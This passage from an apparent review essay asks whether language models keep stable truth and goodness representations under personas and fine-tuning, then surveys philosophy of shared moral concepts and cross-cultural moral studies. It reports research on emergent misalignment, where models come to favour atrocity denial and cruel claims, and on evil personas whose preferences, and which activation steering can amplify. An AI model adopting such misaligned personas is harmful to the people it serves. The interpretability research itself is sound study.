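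The three shifts are not strictly comparable, because claims about the aether differ from Holocaust denial in many ways besides the training that preceded the test. Also, 0.12 appears elsewhere in the paper as the gap between era-believed and era-false statements at an earlier layer, while at the layer used for emergent misalignment that gap is 0.20. There is fairly good evidence that persona fine-tuning has the weakest effect, but it is less clear how much the other two differ.

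Sturgeon and colleagues also compared the truth directions before and after training. Emergent misalignment rotated the direction substantially, to a cosine of about 0.58 with the original, compared with an average of 0.82 at the same layer after persona fine-tuning. They suggest that persona fine-tuning selects a character the model can already play, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes its worldview.

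The rotation only weakly supports that idea, because the deeper character training rotated the direction even further, to 0.40, while apparently moving the statements less. The rotation doesn't account for the shift either, because the shift for atrocity denial grew from 0.29 to 0.48 when Sturgeon and colleagues scored the misaligned model with the original probe.

Sturgeon and colleagues also used a probe to measure attributed belief directly. It separated era-believed from era-false statements with 95 percent accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). A model can therefore encode what people of an era would accept separately from what is true. Some of the accuracy may come from an easier distinction, since obsolete theories probably read differently from invented falsehoods. When they removed this direction from Llama's activations after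 the deeper character training, 61 percent of the gap between the two kinds of statement remained. So attributed belief, at least as measured by this one direction, doesn't account for the whole shift.

### Why one study finds large changes and the other small ones

The findings of Lampinen and colleagues and those of Sturgeon and colleagues may conflict less than they appear to, because the two groups read activations at different points. Lampinen and colleagues read the activation at "Yes" or "No", when the character has already committed to an answer. Sturgeon and colleagues read it at the end of a full statement in the user's turn, before the character has responded. An answer word seems more likely than the end of a statement to carry information about whether a reply suits the role. When Sturgeon and colleagues moved the statements into the assistant's turn, their results hardly changed,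 so the difference in turn probably doesn't explain the conflict by itself. But they did not test bare yes/no answers.

The statements also differ. In Gemma, the role-play reversals affected subjects discussed at length in the conversation. The Darwin prompt gives his period, manner and fields of knowledge but doesn't state that the aether exists. Most era-believed statements are therefore closer to Lampinen and colleagues' generic questions, which stayed stable.

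The effects of prompting aren't always shallow, since Lampinen and colleagues reversed the scores using only text in the conversation. Prompting and retraining may differ in how long their effects last. Later text can undo the effects of a prompt, as the argument between two copies showed, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Retraining does change them, so even effects as small as those of persona fine-tuning don't depend on what the conversation contains.

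Some of the disagreement could arise without any persona. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that telling a model to assess whether statements are correct changes the direction a probe learns and how well the probe transfers to other tasks. A yes/no question also asks for a judgment, unlike a bare statement. Chat formatting affects transfer too. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe, trained on plain text, ranked true statements above false ones in Llama's chat format with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Researchers who looked only at those earlier layers could mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of the character.

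### Moral directions under political personas

Most of this evidence concerns truth, and goodness may behave differently. Sturgeon and colleagues included some moral statements in their tests of emergent misalignment, such as the claim that torturing animals for entertainment is acceptable. On the truth probe, claims in that category moved 0.05 towards "true" in Llama and 0.18 in a Qwen model. The probe measures whether the model treats a moral claim more like a fact, but it doesn't measure where the act lies on a moral direction.

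*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on morality. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes on matched pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as telling a supervisor about a real illness and lying about being ill to avoid a shift. The training used no persona. They then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and applied the same probes.

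On ordinary actions outside the training set, the probes were about 99 percent accurate without a persona and stayed highly accurate when the model played a liberal or a conservative. Their output depended much more on the persona for 300 actions on contested subjects such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. For actions that conservatives usually endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3 and 21 percent under the liberal persona and between 67 and 97 percent under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe. For actions that liberals usually endorse, the output shifted towards "unacceptable" when the model played a conservative.

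A misplaced threshold can't explain this pattern. A uniform shift would move both sets of actions the same way, and a large shift would probably spoil the results on ordinary actions. The direction also seems to work still, since it separates lying from honesty, but the contested actions have changed places along it. This resembles the invented language C, in which the axis stays the same and people disagree about cases. Whether such a disagreement amounts to a different concept of goodness is a separate question.

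Kozlowski and colleagues read the activations just before the model responds, when the conservative persona has changed both attributed goodness and the expected answer, so their probes can't distinguish the two. There is some evidence that their truth probes track the expected answer. Even when playing a conservative, the model rarely took some positions, such as denying that climate change is real, and the probes classified many conservative claims as untrue. The probes seem to have matched what this model would say more closely than what a stereotypical conservative would say. But the model's version of a conservative may accept that climate change is real, in which case attributed belief explains the result equally well.

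To examine how concepts relate to one another, they also built 33 axes for each persona from pairs of opposite words, such as "good" and "bad", and measured where about 9,500 common words fell on them. Without a persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis had almost no relation to its position on the good–bad axis (a correlation of 0.02). Words nearer the liberal end tended to be nearer "good" under the liberal persona (0.75), as did words nearer the conservative end under the conservative persona (0.79). The kind–cruel axis stayed close to the good–bad axis under both personas.

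Averaged over eight models, the differences between the personas' axes correlated at 0.64 with the differences between simpler word models trained separately on liberal and conservative text. This is a closer match with human differences than most of the multilingual studies found. However, the prompts name the two political identities, and the largest change was in how favourably each persona placed its own side. A model could produce that change without any deeper difference in how it represents right and wrong.

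### Whether there is a judgement underneath the persona

The distinction between endorsed and attributed goodness assumes that a model playing a character still has its own evaluation, separate from the character's. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, give some reason to doubt this assumption. They trained a probe to predict which of two tasks Gemma 3 27B would choose when acting as its default assistant. They compared the probe's scores for 500 harmful tasks and harmless versions on the same topics. The probe scored the harmless tasks an average of 4.52 points higher when the model acted as the default assistant, but scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher when it played an evil persona.

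A similar probe that used a separate text-encoding model scored the harmless tasks higher in both cases, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain the reversal. The direction seems to represent what the current character prefers. Adding the direction to the activations as the model wrote could also make the evil persona more evil.

These are preferences between tasks rather than moral judgements, and they predict the evil persona's choices only modestly, with a correlation of 0.24. Still, Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference that stayed the same under every persona and found no clear sign of one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) draws on this work to suggest that the model's representations may themselves depend on the persona, rather than the persona filtering judgements the model has already made. In that case, what looks like the model's own view of goodness is the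 view of its default assistant, which is also a character.

Sturgeon and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for facts. After persona fine-tuning, most of the representation of truth remained intact even when the character denied the truth. Values might work differently, because training text is far more consistent about the Earth's orbit than about abortion.

Retraining may also affect moral directions differently from prompting. In a larger Qwen model, Gilg and colleagues found almost no transfer, either way, between the default assistant and a version further trained to be a sadist. The assistant's direction did modestly predict what the prompted evil persona preferred, but that result came from a different model, so part of the contrast may be due to size or architecture.

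Other recent studies examine only models' answers. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gives models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire while they play various characters. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that personas changed how much blame models assigned in moral dilemmas, but not who received it. These answers can't distinguish endorsed goodness from attributed goodness, because a model that plays its part well will give the character's answer whether it endorses that answer or only attributes it to the character.

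### Training a probe to ignore the persona

A researcher could adapt the repair for opposite day to moral probes by training one on many personas at once, so that each action gets the same score whichever persona the model is playing. If that worked, the probe's direction might represent a concept of goodness that all the personas share, or it might only be a direction in which their differences don't show.

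The remedy is easier to justify for facts, because the correct label doesn't depend on the speaker. Sound can't travel through a vacuum whether or not it is opposite day. But suppose the model plays a Viking who approves of killing for revenge. The probe learns to ignore the Viking's approval if the researcher labels revenge killing as bad for every persona, and to follow it if the labels are the Viking's own judgements. With endorsed goodness as the first coordinate and attributed goodness as the second, the first set of labels leads to w = (1, 0) and the second to w = (0, 1). Both probes can be perfectly accurate on their own labels, but this doesn't show which one has found the model's concept of goodness, because the researcher's choice of labels determined which kind of goodness each probe tracks.

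An invariant probe might also track something other than goodness. Suppose the Viking prompt completely replaces the assistant's evaluation of revenge. A probe could still match the assistant's labels by using a coordinate for physical injury, which no persona changes. It would look like a stable moral direction, but testing it on a wrong that involves no physical injury, such as a broken promise, would expose the mistake.

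Training a probe for invariance can still be informative, because the probe can fail on new cases. The repaired factuality probe was unaffected by opposite day but reversed on chakras, so the repair had not isolated truth. If a moral probe kept working on personas and kinds of wrongdoing that were absent from its training data, that would be fairly good evidence that some evaluation persists whichever character the model plays. It would not show that the characters share that evaluation, because their own views could be represented along another direction in the same activations.

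The choice of test cases, like the choice of labels, can hide a difference. Kozlowski and colleagues' probes look almost perfectly invariant on ordinary actions. A researcher who dropped abortion and gun ownership from the test because they made the probe look unreliable would report excellent transfer, even though the difference inside the model between the liberal and conservative personas would be as large as before.

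## When two uses of "good" express the same concept

A liberal persona and a conservative persona may disagree about abortion because they have different concepts of goodness, or because they share one concept and apply it differently. The difference reading requires a standard for telling these cases apart. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly in debates about people and in thought experiments about imaginary planets, and these standards often conflict.

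The simplest standard is that two uses of "good" express the same concept if they have the same extension, the set of cases to which a concept applies. By this standard, two people who disagree about a single act have different concepts, so they don't really disagree. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) gives an ordinary example in which Jones says that the national president is a crook and Smith denies it. Both may be right, because they may mean the presidents of different countries. Few people think disputes over abortion work like that. A useful standard must let people share a concept while they disagree about what falls under it.

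### A word for commending

The British philosopher R. M. Hare offered such a standard in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and finds that their word for "good" happens to sound like the English one. The missionary applies it to meek and gentle people, while the islanders apply it to bold fighters who take many scalps.

Hare thought that the missionary and the islanders would understand each other and disagree, because both use "good" to commend, which means to hold someone up as a person to admire and imitate. For Hare, this shared use gives the word its shared meaning, and only the criteria for applying it differ. If "good" only described people, the missionary would mean something like "gentle", the islanders would mean something like "fierce", and they would be talking about different things. According to Moral Apologetics' *John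 Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism*, Hare cared all his life about whether people from different cultures could communicate about morality, and he thought the distinction between meaning and criteria was important to that question.

The usual objection is that commending is not enough. *Is Moral a Dirty Word* recounts Philippa Foot's reply that someone might never tread on the lines between paving stones, and expect the same of others, without having a moral principle. Foot thought a moral view must also be serious and concern human good and harm. If she is right, two communities could both use a word that sounds like "good" to commend things and still not share a moral concept.

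Hare's later work offers a partial answer. According to the summary in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund, 2026), Hare held that moral judgements prescribe action, apply to everyone in the same situation and override other considerations. Someone who would lose a job rather than tread on a line, and who demanded the same of everyone, seems to have something like a moral principle, although a silly one. Foot's condition also makes less difference to Hare's own example than one might expect, because the islanders presumably admire fierce men for protecting them, and protection is a human good.

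The missionary's translation has a different problem. In *Good and Evil*, Peter Geach argued that "good" always depends on a noun, even when the speaker leaves it out. "Seggie is good" normally means that Seggie is a good man, but in the right context it could mean that he is a good deerstalker. The islanders may mean "good warrior" while the missionary means "good neighbour", in which case they could agree about how good a warrior and how good a neighbour everyone on the island is. To rule this out, the missionary would have to find out whether the islanders think a person who fights badly has failed as a person, or only as a fighter.

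### Moral Twin Earth

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a very different standard in 1988. He compared moral words to scientific words such as "gold" and "electron", which people used for a long time without knowing what gold or electrons are. On his theory, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include teaching, deference to experts, and reliable ways of recognising clear cases. The property then "regulates" how people use the word.

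The philosopher David Brink suggested that, for "good", the property might be whatever meets human needs and helps people to flourish. This account is attractive because it explains how people can disagree while using the same concept. Scientists with very different theories of the electron still refer to electrons, because electrons regulate their use of the word. Likewise, people with very different views of goodness share one concept as long as the same property regulates what they call good.

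Horgan and Timmons attacked this theory in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It builds on an older one by Hilary Putnam, about a planet that resembles Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different substance, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H₂O. If we say "water contains hydrogen" and they say "water doesn't contain hydrogen", both statements can be true.

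Moral Twin Earth has the same water as Earth but a different morality. Its inhabitants use "good" and "right" much as we do, to assess what people do and to decide what to do themselves. Suppose that a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results, describes the property that regulates our moral words, and that a theory based on duties describes the different property that regulates theirs. No amount of careful reflection would lead the two communities to the same theory.

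Now suppose that we say it is right to break a promise to prevent a greater harm, and they say it is not. On Boyd's theory, "right" works like "water", so our word and theirs refer to different properties, and both statements can be true. Yet if we met these people, we would surely translate their word as "right" and argue with them about promises. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral concepts don't differ just because the properties regulating them do. They call a theory "chauvinistic" if it ties a word's meaning so closely to one group's usage that real disagreements no longer count as disagreements.

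Horgan and Timmons also give an example from Earth. Putnam and a colleague disagreed about whether a government may spend money on welfare, even though both had thought hard about it and knew the relevant facts. Horgan and Timmons think the two probably had different moral standards, which more reflection would not have reconciled. If so, and if different properties regulated their use of moral words, Boyd's theory implies that two philosophers who spoke the same language could not translate each other's moral claims.

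One reply is that Horgan and Timmons misread Boyd's theory. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (Väyrynen 2018) argues that the thought experiment never threatened Boyd's theory, because the theory includes an epistemic constraint on reference. Boyd's definition does require more than a causal link, since the mechanisms must also tend to make people's claims approximately true. Defenders of the thought experiment therefore have to show that each community's use meets this stricter condition for a different property, not just that different properties influence it.

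Another is that people can disagree without contradicting each other. If one friend wants to spend the day at the beach and the other in the mountains, they disagree about what to do, even if neither has said anything false. We and the people of Moral Twin Earth might disagree in this way while using words with different meanings. This weakens the argument, because disagreeing about what to do is then poor evidence for a shared concept. But it doesn't explain why translating their word as "right" seems so natural.

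The philosopher Jorn Sonderholm argued that the intuitions themselves are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Their earlier paper had treated such intuitions as fallible but often powerful evidence about meaning, much as linguists treat a speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical. That seems fair. Moral Twin Earth makes it plausible, but does not prove, that people can share a moral concept even when different properties regulate their use of moral words.

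### A property that attracts reference

Both communities could also refer to the same property despite their different habits, if that property were especially easy to refer to. This idea, called reference magnetism, comes from the philosopher David Lewis. He thought that how people use a word rarely settles what it refers to, because many properties fit their use about equally well. In his view, the word refers to the property that best combines fit with "naturalness", meaning that the property marks a real division in the world. Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, applied the idea to Moral Twin Earth.

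To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a word refers to the property with the highest total of fit and privilege.

| Property | Fit with our use | Fit with the twins' use | Privilege | Our total | Twins' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having the best results | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fulfilling one's duties | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A privileged moral property | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

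If fit alone determined what a word refers to, our word would refer to having the best results and the twins' word would refer to fulfilling duties. If privilege counts too, both words refer to the third property, so the two communities are talking about the same thing and each is wrong about part of it. The theory can also explain why moral words differ from a word like "red". No range of shades is much more privileged than its neighbours, so if speakers drew the line between red and orange elsewhere, "red" would refer to a different range.

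If the twins' use fitted the privileged property at only 0.5, that property's total would be 0.8, and their word would refer to fulfilling duties instead. Magnetism therefore gives two communities a shared concept only if their judgements don't differ too much.

Critics can also ask why any moral property should be privileged. The charge of an electron is a plausible candidate because it appears in basic physics, but describing wrongness in physical terms would take an impractically long description. Van Roojen answers that privilege can depend on the field of inquiry. Species are important divisions in biology, even if they are complicated to describe in terms of physics, and ethics may have important divisions of its own. But the twins could claim the same for their own version of ethics.

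In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) explains the stability of "wrong" through radical interpretation, the idea that a person's thoughts have whatever contents would make that person most reasonable, rather than through the usual kind of magnetism. If people in both communities blame each other for acts they judge "wrong", and it is reasonable to blame people only for acts that really are wrong, then the interpretation that makes them most reasonable is that both words mean wrong. This brings back Hare's idea that a word's role matters most, but it adds an assumption about which acts deserve blame, so anyone who rejects that assumption can reject the explanation.

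### One concept, several conceptions

Philosophers often describe disputes about goodness or justice as disputes between conceptions of a single concept. A conception is a particular view of what falls under the concept. Two people may share the concept of a fair wage, for instance, while one thinks wages should depend on effort and the other on need.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that disputes over their proper use are unavoidable and no argument can settle them. His examples include art, democracy and social justice. People use such a concept to praise an achievement that has several parts, and they rank the parts differently. One person may value democracy mainly for elections and another mainly for equality among citizens, and both know that other people dispute their rankings.

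Gallie illustrated this with an invented championship in which every team plays in its own style and there is no agreed way of scoring. The supporters of each team insist that theirs are the true champions. They are all judging the same game, so they are not just confused about the word "champions".

The objection is that this makes a shared concept too easy to find. A Briton and an American may both say that football is the greatest game in the world, but they are talking about different games rather than defending different conceptions of the same game. Gallie tried to exclude such cases by requiring rival users to trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they all accept, such as an artistic tradition. That may work for art, but it is harder to see what exemplar English and Swahili speakers would share for goodness.

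Someone who wants to keep the distinction could replace the exemplar with platitudes, such as the principle that one ought not to do what is wrong, all things considered. A community that rejected this principle would probably lack the concept of wrongness. But Horgan and Timmons point out that platitudes this obvious are not enough to determine which property a moral word refers to. On this view, two communities can share the concept of wrongness without sharing anything that settles whether breaking a promise is wrong.

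### Same role, different reference

Most of these proposals treat a shared role as a reason to count two uses as expressing the same concept. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund asks whether two concepts could have the same role in guiding action and still refer to different properties. He imagines a community that uses a word "ought*" exactly as we use "ought", to decide what to do and to advise and criticise each other. But what we ought to do and what we ought* to do are sometimes incompatible. Eklund calls such pairs of concepts "conflicting alternatives".

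Suppose we learn that we ought to keep a promise and that we ought* to break it. Both claims are true, so neither community has made a mistake. We can't settle what to do by saying that we ought to do what we ought to do, because the other community can say just as truly that they ought* to do what they ought* to do. If we claim to have better reasons, they can claim to have better reasons*. Any word we use to choose between the concepts belongs to one community or the other. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes a similar point about a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who learns both sets of truths and still has to decide which set to act on.

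Eklund thinks this is a problem for "ardent realists", who believe that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. Ordinary moral realists can accept that there are truths about both what we ought to do and what we ought* to do, without claiming that reality favours either. Eklund says this may be his own view.

The obvious response is to deny that conflicting alternatives are possible. In *Quasi-Naturalism and the Problem of Alternative Normative Concepts*, Camil Golub argues that concepts with the same role in deliberation, criticism and advice must also have the same reference. Eklund doubts this, partly because it seems mysterious how a role in motivating people could determine which property a word refers to. He adds that even if it could, another community might have normative concepts that are not straightforward counterparts of ours, and we would still have to choose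 which system to live by. In *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, McPherson (2018) argues that even if role did fix reference, this would do nothing to secure ardent realism.

Eklund's argument is useful for interpreting probes because it separates a concept's role from the acts it picks out. A researcher might find that a model uses one internal direction to recommend actions in English and another to recommend actions in Swahili. This would be evidence that the directions have the same role, but it would not show that they pick out the same acts as good. Philosophers disagree about whether picking out different acts would make them different concepts.

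### Concepts as positions in a network

In the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland suggested that the content of a neural network's representation depends on its position in the network's activation space. For example, a network that has learned to recognise faces might place male faces in one region and female faces in another, with similar faces close together.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in the early 1990s that positions can be compared only between spaces with the same axes. If one network has 40 units (and so 40 axes) and another has 80, there is no fact about whether a point in the first is in the same place as a point in the second. Churchland could match axes across the networks by what they represent, such as the width of the nose, but that would assume the two networks have representations with the same content, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

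Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered this objection in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and in a longer article in 2000. Their idea was to compare distances between points instead of positions. One gives both networks the same inputs and, for every pair of inputs i and j, computes

distance(i, j) = |h(i) − h(j)|

where h is the activation for an input. Each network then has its own list of distances, and the correlation between the two lists measures how similarly the networks represent the inputs. The networks need not have the same number of units, because a distance is a single number however many coordinates lie behind it. When Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort colours, the representations were similar even between networks with different numbers of units and different ways of encoding the inputs.

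Here is how this would work for two languages. Suppose that a model places four deeds at these points:

| Deed | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuing a stranger | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Returning a wallet | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Telling a lie | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Beating someone | (−3, 0) | (0, −3) |

The moral directions are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0 and an English probe fails on B. But the distances between all six pairs are the same in both languages. For example, the rescue is 2 from the wallet and 6 from the beating in both, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1.

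Neuroscientists developed a similar method, called representational similarity analysis. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) uses it to compare brain recordings with computer models, whose units have no obvious match in the brain. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) adds a family of measures that emphasise topology over exact geometry. Roughly, they depend less on exact distances and more on which points are neighbours. The measured difference between two representations therefore depends partly on which differences the researcher chose to ignore.

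Distances among these four deeds can't show which end is good and which is bad, a weakness that matters especially for goodness. Suppose that in language B the beating were at (0, 3), the lie at (0, 1), the wallet at (0, −1) and the rescue at (0, −3). The good and bad deeds would have swapped ends, but all six distances would stay the same and the correlation would still be 1. A researcher could add other texts, such as descriptions of praise and punishment, and check which deeds lie near them. This helps, but it brings back the role of goodness in guiding action, which the distances alone left out.

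Similar distances can also have different causes. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that representational similarity analysis can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms inside complex systems. Suppose the second axis in language B follows the approval of village elders. If the elders approve of each deed in the test set exactly as much as it is good, the distances will still match the English ones perfectly. To distinguish goodness from the elders' approval, the test set would have to include deeds for which the two differ.

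The method also depends on matching inputs, which is easy with colours and harder with sentences. A translator must decide which sentence in B corresponds to "She returned the wallet", but can do this without deciding whether B has a word that means "good", because the sentence only describes what someone did.

Fodor and Lepore's original objection has less force against a comparison of two languages inside one model, because the languages share coordinates. But the same coordinate may still represent different things in each language. And if position alone determined content, a uniform shift like the one in language A would change what every text meant, which is implausible.

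### The standards applied to languages B and C

In language B, good and bad texts differ along a new axis, so the comparison is between two representations inside the model. In language C, they differ along the same axis as in English, but speakers reverse half of the labels. The comparison is then mainly between those speakers and English speakers, whose judgements the model follows.

| Standard | Language B | Language C |
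|---|---|---|
| Same extension | One concept, as far as the tested texts show | Two |
| Same role (Hare) | One if both axes lead the model to recommend actions | One |
| Same regulating property (Boyd) | Two if the second axis follows the elders' approval | Two, unless one side is mistaken about a single property |
| Reference magnetism | One if a privileged property fits both axes well enough | One if the privilege is strong enough |
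| Concept and conception | One, perhaps with two conceptions | One, with two conceptions |
| Role and reference both matter (Eklund) | Two if the axes have the same role but pick out different acts | Two if the words have the same role but refer to different properties |
| Same position (Churchland) | Two | One inside the model |
| Same distances (Laakso and Cottrell) | One | One inside the model |

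Hare's standard gives an odd result for B. Suppose the second axis does follow the elders' approval. If the model also recommends whatever the elders would approve of when it writes in B, then by Hare's standard it has the same concept of goodness in both languages and has adopted the elders' criteria in B. If the model only records what the elders think and recommends something else, the second axis does not represent a concept of goodness. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find out how each axis affects what the model writes.

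For C, the standards differ mainly in whether they allow for large errors. Defenders of reference magnetism can say that English speakers and speakers of C refer to the same property and that at least one group is often wrong about it. But a property that matches every English label matches only half the labels in C. Magnetism would have to be very strong to overcome that mismatch, unless the test happened to focus on the cases where the two groups disagree most. Hare can accept any amount of disagreement, as long as both groups use the word to commend.

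The last two standards apply only to activations, so they can't show whether speakers of C have a different concept. The model has one concept in both languages by either standard, but that may be because it never learned how speakers of C judge these cases.

There is no neutral way to count the concepts in B and C, so anyone who reports "different moral concepts" should say which standard they used. For most questions about goodness, role seems the best place to start. Someone who wants to know whether a model has its own values in Swahili presumably cares about what it would recommend, and would have little interest in a concept that doesn't affect its recommendations. Reference still matters, because two directions with the same role could lead the model to recommend opposite things.

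### Thin and thick terms

Everything so far concerns words like "good", "right" and "ought", which philosophers call thin because they evaluate something without describing it much. Thick terms, such as "cruel", "chaste" and "filial", both evaluate and describe. Hare's islanders could call a killer good for taking many scalps without misusing the word, but calling him chaste for that reason would be a misuse.

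The claim that two communities have different concepts is easier to defend for thick terms, because the descriptive part of their meaning can differ. One community may think that being filial means caring for one's parents in old age, while another thinks it also requires obedience and long mourning. It is reasonable to say that they have different concepts, but they can still use the thin term "good" to argue about whether a good son must obey his father. If their thin terms differed in meaning too, they might have no words left to state their disagreement, as Eklund's argument about "ought*" suggests.

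Hare would divide a thick term into a description and a commendation, so that "chaste" would mean something like "sexually restrained, and good for being so". Others, including the philosopher John McDowell, doubt that a thick term can always be divided this way. They argue that an outsider who doesn't understand why a community admires chastity may be unable to predict which new cases its members will call chaste. If they are right, a probe could also have trouble with a thick term in a new language, because its training examples would not show what they have in common.

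The moral foundations that Hu and colleagues compared in English and Chinese are all thicker concepts than goodness. A model could therefore have two concepts of loyalty that involve different duties, and evaluate both with a single concept of goodness.

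## How far human moral concepts are universal

People may share one concept of goodness while differing over loyalty or purity. This matters for probes because models learn from human text. If English and Swahili speakers have the same moral concepts, a probe that fails to transfer between their languages is probably faulty, but if their concepts differ, the failure may reflect that difference.

"Moral concepts are universal" can mean at least four things: that every language has a word for "good", that people everywhere approve of some of the same acts, that they draw the same boundary between moral matters and other matters such as manners or law, or that they rank moral values in the same order when those values conflict. The first could be true even if the other three were false, and the evidence for each is different.

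### Words for good and bad

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard claim that every language has words for GOOD and BAD. They count these among a few dozen basic meanings that speakers of any language can use to explain more complicated ones. But the claim doesn't extend to the rest of the English moral vocabulary. Wierzbicka noted that many languages have no word for "morality", or even for "right" and "wrong" (cited in Berniūnas, 2019, *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD “morality”*).

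If Wierzbicka and Goddard are correct, people everywhere evaluate things. These evaluations need not be moral, because "good" also applies to knives, harvests and weather. People may also differ in what they call good. In Hare's thought experiment, the islanders have a word for "good" and apply it to men who take scalps.

### Seven kinds of conduct in 60 societies

The best-known evidence that people approve of the same acts comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019). They defend morality-as-cooperation, the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They use game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, from helping relatives to respecting property, and predict that people in every society will consider all seven good.

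They tested this on ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living in a society. The 60 societies came from an archive's standard sample of the world's regions, with at least 1,200 pages on each. They collected 3,460 paragraphs that the archive's indexers had filed under "ethics" or "norms", or that a keyword search found. Three coders then looked for signs that people in the society considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad.

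The coders found 962 such judgements, and 961 were positive. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they admired open theft because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk valued respect for property.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval (out of 60) |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
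| Returning favours and avenging injuries | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 |

When a value was not found in a society, the archive usually lacked evidence about it. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies that had more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43). However, evidence from only a few societies can't rule out exceptions. If the nine societies with evidence on fairness were a random sample, finding no exceptions among them would be compatible with exceptions in up to a third of all societies. For property, the same calculation gives about 7 percent.

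One criticism is that the coders may have imposed their own idea of morality on the texts. Two of the three coders also wrote the study. They narrowed the paragraphs down to 1,426 before the third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, saw any of them, so the third coder couldn't find counterexamples they had overlooked. Agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For fairness it was only 0.14, because the third coder had counted sharing in general as fairness. But Curry and colleagues report that the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph expressed approval, never about whether a behaviour was good or bad.

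The coding rules are a more serious problem. Under the instructions, a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Coders could therefore have treated an ethnographer's neutral description of who owns which field as evidence that people consider respect for property good. The ethnographies also already described local views in the ethnographers' own moral vocabulary. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and punishment, raises similar concerns about databases coded from ethnographies, including missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

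In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked why people consider cooperation morally good, and not just pleasant, like ice cream. The study doesn't answer this. Its evidence supports the claim that people everywhere approve of some acts, but not that they all have a distinct category of moral approval.

Bloom also doubted that all of morality concerns cooperation, since people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust. Curry and colleagues reply that many such rules may solve problems of cooperation. For example, rules about corpses may protect other people from infection. These explanations are mostly untested, and a theory that can fit so many cases is hard to refute. But the finding about the seven behaviours could be true even if the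 general theory is wrong.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by counting words by computer. The researchers listed words for virtues and vices in each of the seven areas, with help from five colleagues who already knew the theory, then expanded the lists with a database of related words and removed irrelevant ones. They again found most of the seven values in most societies, with minor differences by region and by how people obtained their food.

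This is good evidence that ethnographers write about these subjects almost everywhere, but weaker evidence about whether people approve of them. The lists fix in advance which words count as virtues, so a report that some people despised loyalty would still add to the count for loyalty. The study also isn't fully independent of the first, because it uses the same archive and theory and shares an author.

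### Where people draw the boundary of morality

People can agree that an act is wrong and still disagree about whether it is *immoral*. Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) studied this in three surveys of Chinese and Western participants, reported in *Immorality East and West*. They translated "immoral" as *bu daode*, and 46 of 47 bilingual students they consulted gave or chose the same translation.

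In the first survey, about 600 students completed a sentence describing what an immoral person does. Killing was among the ten most common answers in Canada and Australia, but almost no Chinese participants mentioned it. The second survey gave 480 students the same list of 26 behaviours and asked them to label each as "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". In Beijing, 70 percent called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11 percent of Westerners. Killing a person was called immoral by 42 percent in Beijing and 81 percent of Westerners.

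The 58 percent of Beijing students who did not call killing immoral all still called it wrong, but they thought "immoral" was the wrong word for it. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students may see killing as a matter for the law, and as too extreme to be about morality. Confucian tradition links morality to cultivating good character in daily life, so rudeness can seem a more typical moral failing than murder.

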